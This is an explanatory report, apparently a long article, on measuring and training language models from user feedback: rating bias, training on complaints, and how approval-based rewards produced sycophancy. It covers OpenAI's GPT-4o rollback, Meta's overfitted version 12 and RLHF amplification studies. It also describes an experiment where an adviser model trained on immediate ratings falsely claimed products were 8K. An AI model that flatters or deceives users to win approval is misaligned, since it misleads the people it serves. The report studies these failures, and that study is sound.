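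Both percentages come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which describes an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Its public abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the system. Morandi co-wrote both works, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The Cisco paper calls the 83% "recovered", which suggests that it came from the correction method and not from checking conversations. That method did badly in Morandi and Viswanathan's later test.

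### Reweighting by topic

The original method first sorts interactions into topics. Software converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups requests with similar numbers. A statistical model estimates how often users rate answers in each topic and what proportion of the answers are good. If a topic has few ratings, the model pulls that topic's estimates towards the average of the other topics. The method then averages the proportions of good answers, weighting each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of the ratings.

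Suppose an assistant handles 9,000 writing requests and 1,000 billing questions. Users rate 90 of the writing answers, 81 of them positively, and 200 of the billing answers, 60 of them positively. Across all ratings, 141 out of 290 are positive, or 49%. Weighting each category's positive rate by its share of requests gives a success rate of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%.

This corrects for topics that attract more ratings than others. It doesn't help if dissatisfied users are more likely to rate within the same topic, because each topic's estimated success rate is still too low. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore also tried models that estimate separate response rates for good and bad outcomes (g and h in the odds formula).

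Ratings alone can't determine those rates. Suppose 1,000 interactions on one topic produce 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. The table shows three possible explanations.

| True success rate | Good outcomes rated | Bad outcomes rated |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 40% |

All three would produce the same ratings. More ratings wouldn't help the developer tell them apart, because the developer has only two counts from which to estimate three unknowns. The same problem arises in Han's example of two worlds that no learner can distinguish.

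A high share of positive ratings is just as ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about 75% of thumbs ratings for Anthropic's assistant Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. If Claude was succeeding 95% of the time, dissatisfied users were about six times as likely to rate it as satisfied ones. If it was succeeding 60% of the time, satisfied users were twice as likely to rate it.

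### What prior knowledge adds

Morandi and Viswanathan address this by giving the model priors, rough expectations that it combines with the data. The researchers expect satisfied users to rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users to rate about 2.5 times as often. In the example with 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, a ratio of 2.5 gives a success rate of 56%. But ratios between 1.4 and 4.6 are also quite likely under the prior, and those give success rates from 41% to 70%.

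They tested the models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of language model answers that GPT-4 has scored out of ten. They counted a score of seven or more as good, which gave a true success rate of 62%. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time. Dissatisfied users rated more often, by a factor that varied between topics up to a chosen maximum. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true success rate, in percentage points.

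| Maximum factor | Plain average | Topic reweighting | Separate response rates, weak priors | Separate response rates, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 24 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36 | 26 | 33 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | 36 | 13 |

The informed model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points. The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points over the same range, but the detailed results start at 2.5. With a maximum factor of 10, the four models without informed priors were wrong by 22 to 33 points. One of them was topic reweighting, the core of Gupta and Morandi's method.

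The test favoured the informed priors because satisfied users in the simulation rated 7% of the time on average, exactly the rate built into the model. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the informed model did worse than the plain average because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. The priors would also have corrected too little for the deployment that the paper cites. Applying a ratio of 2.5 to an apparent success rate of 34% gives 56%, well below 83%.

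For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the expected ratio by dividing the thumbs-down on the company's dashboard by the thumbs-up. This shortcut assumes that the system succeeds half the time, so putting the ratio back into the odds formula always gives a success rate of 50%, whatever the ratings were. They argue that the priors are loose enough to allow for any plausible success rate, which they take to be between 30% and 70%, but the success rate in their own example is 83%.

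### Checking the conversations nobody rated

A developer can avoid guessing the ratio by checking a random sample of rated and unrated conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports such a check for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022. Users had rated about 4% of its messages, and about half of those ratings were positive. Three paid raters then voted on each message in a sample. They classed 83% of messages overall as good, and 82.5% of the unrated ones. By the odds formula, users were about five times as likely to give a thumbs-down to a bad message as a thumbs-up to a good one.

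But the formula works only if users and raters agree about what is bad, and here they often didn't. The raters approved of about half the messages users had disliked, including 53% of those users had called nonsensical. If the raters were right every time, users had rated 3.3% of the good messages and 6.8% of the bad ones, a ratio of only about two. The rest of the gap comes mainly from thumbs-down ratings on messages the raters considered good. The raters may have been more objective, but they may also have missed what a user was asking for.

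The ratio also differed between groups of users. It was about 5.5 in ordinary conversations and about 3.7 in those where a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. A developer who used one ratio for both groups would compare them incorrectly, so an audit has to sample each group or topic the developer wants to compare.

An audit can be small. In the Cisco simulation with a maximum factor of 10, users rated one interaction in six, and the informed model's 95% interval for the success rate still ran from 38% to 72%. Accurately checking about 30 randomly chosen interactions would give an interval about as narrow. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend having people judge a small set of interactions to check the model's estimate, but this audit could replace the model when only the overall success rate is needed.

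Developers can also ask randomly chosen users for a rating, though uneven response rates can bias the result, as they can in surveys about recommendations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used an optional 11-question pop-up survey, offered to selected groups of users. The bias can be larger when fewer people respond. Suppose that 80% of the responses to a survey are positive. If 90% of the people asked responded, between 72% and 82% of everyone asked are satisfied. If only 40% responded, the range is 32% to 92%.

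### What users write next

Many users who ignore the rating buttons still reveal what they thought of an answer in their next message. They may point out a mistake, repeat the request or say thank you. Estimates of how often users give this kind of feedback vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 8% were negative and 1% positive, so tone gave them a signal more than 13 times as often as the thumbs buttons did. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a broader definition. They had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Leaving out the opening request of each conversation, the shares were:

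| Type of follow-up | Share |
|---|---|
| New request | 55% |
| Another attempt, with a correction or more detail | 36% |
| The same request repeated | 7% |
| Praise | 2% |

Some of the 36% were users refining their own request, so the share of real complaints is lower. Manual counts also found little praise. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found nine cases of praise in 300 conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), by Liu, Zhang and Choi, describes positive feedback as rare and negative feedback as frequent later in conversations.

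By contrast, eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that automated classifiers found more than four times as many positive follow-ups as negative ones in ChatGPT by mid-2025. The ratio was highest, at 7 to 1, when people were expressing themselves, and lowest for multimedia and technical help. WildChat's answers come from older models, which may explain part of the difference. A classifier that infers satisfaction from the whole exchange would also find more of it than one that looks for explicit praise.

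None of these figures covers the last answer in a conversation, because users send nothing after it, whether they got what they needed or gave up.

### Training on the content of a complaint

If training treated each complaint as a score of −1 and ignored everything else, a model could learn to avoid whatever draws complaints, much as Composer learned to avoid edits. But a written complaint often explains what the user wanted instead. Recent methods use this explanation to move the model towards a better answer, so they depend less on the ratio of complaints to thank-yous.

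Jin and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, they found follow-ups that contained a correction, had the model rewrite its earlier answer accordingly, and trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, which also covers users who gave no feedback, the model produced 64 answers to a user's request, and a reward model selected the best and worst using a summary of that user's past conversations. These selections are still estimates of what a silent user would have liked, so the method doesn't recover the missing ratings.

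They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on WildChat. Another language model, o3, then acted as the user and judged whether the trained model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones were better.

| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% |
| Rewards based on the user's history | 51.3% |

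Most of the improvement from the first method came from the rewriting itself, and the users' comments added about six points. In a small study, ten people preferred both trained models to the untrained one in just under three-quarters of comparisons. Jin and colleagues also tested mathematics, where answers can be right or wrong. Simulated users pointed to the faulty step in a solution without correcting it, and training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

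The method depended heavily on discarding poor data. In one comparison, the guided rewrites raised the model's score by 23.4 points with a filter based on reward models, but by only 2.5 points without it. The researchers attribute this to low-quality requests and harmful or inconsistent feedback. Their set-up may also have added noise. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they replaced them with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so some complaints were probably about mistakes that the new answers didn't contain.

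Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-ups without a reward model or a rewrite. Their method, self-distillation, shows the model the user's next message as a hint and recalculates the probability of each token in the answer that the user had already received. The training signal for a token is

log (probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

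Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and objects to the extra words. If the token "water" has a probability of 40% without the objection in the model's input and 10% with it, its signal is log (0.10 / 0.40), or −1.4, and training makes it less likely in such answers. The probability of "Yes" stays the same or rises. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 work the same way, except that Cursor writes the hint.

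When a follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, a change of subject counted as neutral or slightly positive, so users who moved on without comment did not penalize the answer. This matters because more than half of WildChat's follow-ups are new requests.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset chosen for its abundant feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on four other tests rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the score on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on those difficult requests.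 The main tests don't measure refusals or excessive caution, so they can't show whether training on complaints made the models more hesitant. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a user with a fair complaint from one trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Whether language-model judges undervalue feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi concluded that follow-up messages are a noisy source of training data. They had a model improve its answers with and without the user's feedback, and a reward model scored the versions written without it higher. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the automated judging is at fault.

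To test this, they took 500 good answers to difficult requests and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error. One kind removed a crucial detail, so that a database command meant to delete inactive accounts would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's explanation of the problem. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints, which had no original correct answer for comparison.

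| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Even being told only that something was wrong helped, raising the smaller model's rate on planted errors to about 60%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better in the cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, it chose the fixed version in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and in 54% when Qwen3-8B had. For planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. Ties counted as mistakes, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but a judge that could identify the problem should have scored close to 100%.

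The proposed explanation is that a model, when judging, tends to overlook the same errors it couldn't fix when writing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's answers to planted errors, it chose the fixed version 88% of the time if it had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed feedback. The versions written without feedback also had more style changes, which the judge seemed to favor.

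The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. For real complaints, a language model saw the complaint and judged whether a new answer had addressed it. Its agreement with human checkers was weak, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. An answer can also do what a user asked and still be wrong. The researchers kept only the complaints they thought should apply to anyone with the same question, about 48% of those they found, so raw feedback would be less useful than these results suggest.

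If the judges do have this blind spot, it affects the audits as well as the training. A language model that grades unrated conversations could pass errors it would have made itself, making the estimated success rate too high. The filter Jin and colleagues used could also discard some of the most valuable corrections, because it drops any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to be just as useful in training, but their experiments only had models revise individual answers.

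## Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT and Meta's chat characters: approval that arrives before harm

Feedback makes a system look worse than it is when satisfied users say nothing, and better than it is when users approve of an answer before they know how it turned out. Users can click thumbs-up in a second, while the answer is still on the screen. If the advice was bad, they may not find out for weeks, and by then they have little reason to look up the old conversation and change the rating.

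Suppose that people show an assistant their business plans. A flattering answer pleases 90% of them, but within three months 30% of those regret following it. A frank answer pleases 70%, and only 5% of those regret it. The flattering answer gets better same-day ratings, but after three months slightly more people are still pleased with the frank one (66.5%, against 63%). A developer who trains on the same-day ratings encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

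### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, and in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

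OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Two small changes could therefore combine to reverse the ranking, even if each had passed its own test.

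The finished update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the company chose it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

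Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts say that OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers when it decided to launch. Its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

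OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. OpenAI also found that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

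### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, that the tests looked good, that some testers had doubts and that it launched anyway. It is more careful about causes, saying in an "early assessment" that each of the changes "may have played a part". It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so "likely" amplified the shift. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

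Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports retraining the same model without the thumbs reward, which would be the direct test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from OpenAI teams that examined what went into HH, who found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had that fault, so the reward added in April can't explain all of the sycophancy.

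It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from delay. In its first account, OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But users were complaining about flattery within two days of the launch. The problem there was mostly that the A/B test counted thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage, which recorded that kind of annoyance poorly. Delay better explains slower harms such as emotional reliance, which later led OpenAI to restrict what ChatGPT does in conversations about mental health.

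User approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as the measure used to pick HH from the finalists. Removing the thumbs reward would have left the second influence in place. OpenAI responded to both influences. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and added sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. It also said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

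In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that by August it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not say what those measures were or how much they counted. It still tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product was useful. HH had done well on daily return, so that measure would not have caught the problem.

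### Ratings within a conversation at Meta

Meta has published more detail about what goes wrong when a model learns from thumbs ratings. The company lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, the first seven of which came before the public launch in July 2024.

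Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth (how regularly the average user engages over a week) and depth (how much people engage if they do so at all). In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both.

The main reward came from a model that had learned from trained annotators' choices between pairs of responses. The team also built models to predict five user signals:

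- the user continues the conversation within ten minutes
- the user reacts with a heart
- the user reacts with a thumbs-up
- the user reacts with a thumbs-down
- the user writes a comment about the response

Only the models that predicted whether users would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep. In a small study, both mostly ranked versions the same way as the annotator-based reward model. But neither was suitable as a direct reward, partly because of when people click.

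Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but not to an earlier response that asked them to clarify their request. The thumbs-up model therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Suppose an immediate long answer satisfies 60% of users, asking a question first raises this to 80%, and 5% of satisfied users give a thumbs-up, always to the final answer.

| First response | Thumbs-up on that response | Users satisfied in the end |
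|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 3% | 60% |
| Clarifying question | 0% | 80% |

The final answer that follows the question gets a thumbs-up 4% of the time, but the question gets no credit. Meta's reinforcement learning treats the conversation so far as fixed and improves only the next response, so it would not pass credit back to the question. Sharing each rating among all the responses in a conversation would help the question, but it would also reward any mistakes made along the way. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many questions.

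Thumbs also clustered at the end of conversations, where people and characters tend to thank each other and say good night. A model that predicts thumbs from text will learn to associate these pleasantries with approval, whether or not they caused it. A chat model trained to raise the prediction could earn reward by being ingratiating at any point in a conversation. Nie and colleagues say this reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They give no figures for how common either timing pattern was.

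The signal for continuing a conversation also mislabels slow replies. Someone who reads a message, makes dinner and replies an hour later counts as having left, a fake negative much like a late purchase in advertising. The signal probably also penalizes friendly goodbyes, which the thumbs signal rewards.

Two other faults had less to do with timing. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

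### The failure of version 12

In version 12, training pushed the reward too far. Meta compares two versions by having both respond to the same prompts. The new version's win rate is how often a reward model scores its response higher. Successful versions usually had a win rate of 50–65% on user traffic. Version 12 reached 70.7%, but only 43.7% on traffic from Meta's own testers and annotators. When real users tried it, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

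Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to the reward model, raising its scores in ways that no longer matched what users wanted. They don't attribute the failure to thumbs ratings. The reward model relied mainly on annotators' choices, and they don't separate the effect of each signal. Versions 11 and 12 both used far more emoji than earlier versions, but version 11 raised depth by 18.2%.

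Even the increase in emoji may not have come from the reward. In another experiment, the team removed all emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emoji directly. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A flattering tone could presumably spread the same way.

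After version 12, Meta stopped using user signals as direct rewards and used them only to help choose training examples. For each prompt, the system generates several candidate responses and keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. The chat model then learns to imitate the kept responses. The team also capped the win rate, giving the limit as 65% in one place, with 60% as the ideal, and as 70% in another.

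The next three versions brought engagement back up, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Other parts of the training changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much the cap or the new use of signals contributed to these gains.

They also don't show that the characters became less sycophantic. Meta's main measures of response style include preachiness, false refusals and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. The team counts this as an improvement, and it may be one, but neither this measure nor engagement over a week can distinguish deserved encouragement from flattery.

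### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

OpenAI and Meta both blame users' ratings for some of the sycophancy they saw. Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training in general, meaning RLHF and related methods that train a model on people's choices between responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when such training makes the problem worse. They consider prompts that imply a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. In the ideal form of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. It follows that

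odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁ / m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing responses that the model would have given before training, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. The table shows the result if every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
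| 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 13% |

Training with the same biased reward does much more harm to a model that already tends to agree with false beliefs. A model that never agreed with them would stay that way, because in this analysis training can amplify a tendency but cannot create one.

The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons of responses. Under the standard statistical model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing response over the correction 62% of the time. But the overall win rate doesn't determine the average reward. Suppose that nine-tenths of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest endorse something plainly dangerous and win 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of a correction. By the formula, anything but very weak training would still increase agreement,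 because the highest-scoring responses matter most.

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three publicly available reward models. They used factual questions that included a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. Some of that gap may reflect style, since a model told to agree probably also sounds more encouraging.

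They then had a different model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The reward models therefore favoured accuracy more often than agreement, and the overall effect depends on what people ask.

Meta's new use of thumbs ratings is much like best-of-N, since it ranks several candidates and keeps the best. Choosing a model version from a handful of finalists by A/B test is similar. Picking the best of a few optimises less strongly than training on a score for thousands of steps, but it can still favour flattery if the ranking does.

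As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = (1/β) × log (m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the example in the table, the penalty is 0.5, exactly the size of the gap. It would hold the first model at 20% agreement without bringing it any lower. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is hard when agreement is only implied. They proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not train a model with it.

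Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people may prefer a response that matches their own beliefs. An independent rater would share the user's misconception less often. They did not test this conjecture, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which all come from the person who asked the question. The AI newsletter Interconnects made the same suggestion in a commentary on the GPT-4o update.

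### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) argues that most sycophancy is present before preference training starts. It studies three small models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate example responses to requests, and preference training follows. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

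The researchers gave every copy three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The second measures how often it sides with the opinion of a user who has described their beliefs, with 50% being neutral. The third measures how often a model giving advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

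| Test | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
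| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, the instruction-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's score for opinions, which rose 11.7 points during the training stage with checkable answers.

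Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Strengthening the pattern made the models more sycophantic, though in OLMo 3 it had little effect on open-ended answers. Examples from instruction tuning and preference training triggered the pattern to a broadly similar degree. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples, and the four datasets that triggered the pattern most in each model came from instruction tuning.

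The percentages slightly understate the effect of preference training. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test, so Tülu 3's instruction-tuned copy had 83% of the later copy's excess over neutral, rather than the 92% given by dividing the raw scores. The rise from 84.8% to 92.0% looks small because scores near the top have little room to rise, but it doubled the odds of siding with the user.

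A more serious limitation, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that larger commercial models wrote much of the instruction-tuning data. Those models had been through preference training and may have passed on behaviors they learned from it. None of the three small models was trained on thumbs ratings from its own users, so the study provides little evidence about the reward OpenAI added in April 2025.

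The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues' formula has two parts, the odds before training and the multiplier. Yang and colleagues find that the starting odds are high and that the multiplier is sometimes above 1 and sometimes below, as one would expect if agreement earns higher rewards on only some prompts. They also find that the preferred responses in all three models' preference data triggered the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model probably has to work on both the instruction-tuning examples and the ratings.

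### Preferences, judges and user profiles

In a third study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured the bias in people's choices. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. For three public collections of human preferences, they had a language model judge whether the user's claims were valid and how far each response endorsed them.

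In all three collections, the share of comparisons where the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share where it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in each, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

The collections differed sharply on false moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, annotators preferred disagreement by 2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. But the collections differ in many other ways, and in the third, where paid workers acted as users, the preference for agreement was only 3.4 points.

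The problem can also appear when a language model does the rating instead of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rewards from a language-model judge, which used written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of criteria rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained with criteria favouring these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with criteria favouring the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. When they used 20 random values, the differences went both ways.

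They found a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, so the numbers may not carry over to real products, but the results make OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

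None of these studies varied when people gave their ratings, but by Shapira and colleagues' formula, the timing could reverse the result. If people choose agreement over correction 62% of the time when they first read the responses, but only 40% of the time after acting on the advice, the reward gap changes from +0.5 to −0.4. With β at 4, a model that starts by agreeing with 20% of false beliefs would end at 65% after training on the early choices, and at about 5% after training on the late ones.

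## Hindsight experiments: rating advice after seeing its consequences

Developers may have to wait months for ratings from people who know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to avoid the wait by simulating the consequences. They trained some advisers on ratings that a simulated customer gave as soon as the conversation ended, and others on hindsight feedback, which the customer gave after finding out whether the product was suitable.

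### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess where it will lead, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues call the benefit that the customer expects the foresight value. In simplified form:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

The sum runs over possible states of the world, such as a television having 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) or not having it. U(s) is how well the customer does in state s, given what they decide to buy. The probability b(s) is the customer's own, after talking to the adviser. The hindsight value replaces it with a probability w(s) from a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation:

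hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

The adviser can still change the hindsight value by influencing what the customer buys, which is the purpose of advice. But describing a television as 8K raises only b(s), because the description doesn't change the television.

In one of the researchers' examples, a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the shop's three models is 8K. The adviser trained on immediate ratings said that two of them were, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none were. On the researchers' scale, a suitable product at the lowest available price is worth 1, an unsuitable product −1 and no purchase 0. If the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that the two televisions are 8K and they buy the cheaper one, the purchase is worth −1.

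| Adviser's claim | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models are 8K | Buys one | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 |
| No model is 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value favours the false claim, and training on hindsight value favours the true one.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The adviser could see a table of the features, with some marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the table, or sometimes even the prices, so they had to ask.

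Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as advisers. A much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the consequences. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy from each, and chose the shop with the better service. In the main hindsight version, it saw whether its purchases met its requirement before choosing between the shops. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task for training, and tested the advisers on 1,200 other cases.

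They measured the result by true utility, which uses the scale above but gives less credit when the customer overpays. If a product is suitable, its utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In another television example, two 8K models cost $1,860 and $1,438, and a third model with an unspecified resolution costs $1,010. Buying the $1,438 model scores 1, and buying the $1,860 model scores 0.77. The adviser trained on immediate ratings said the $1,010 model was 8K, and the customer bought it. The hindsight-trained adviser recommended the $1,438 model.

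### Higher satisfaction, worse purchases

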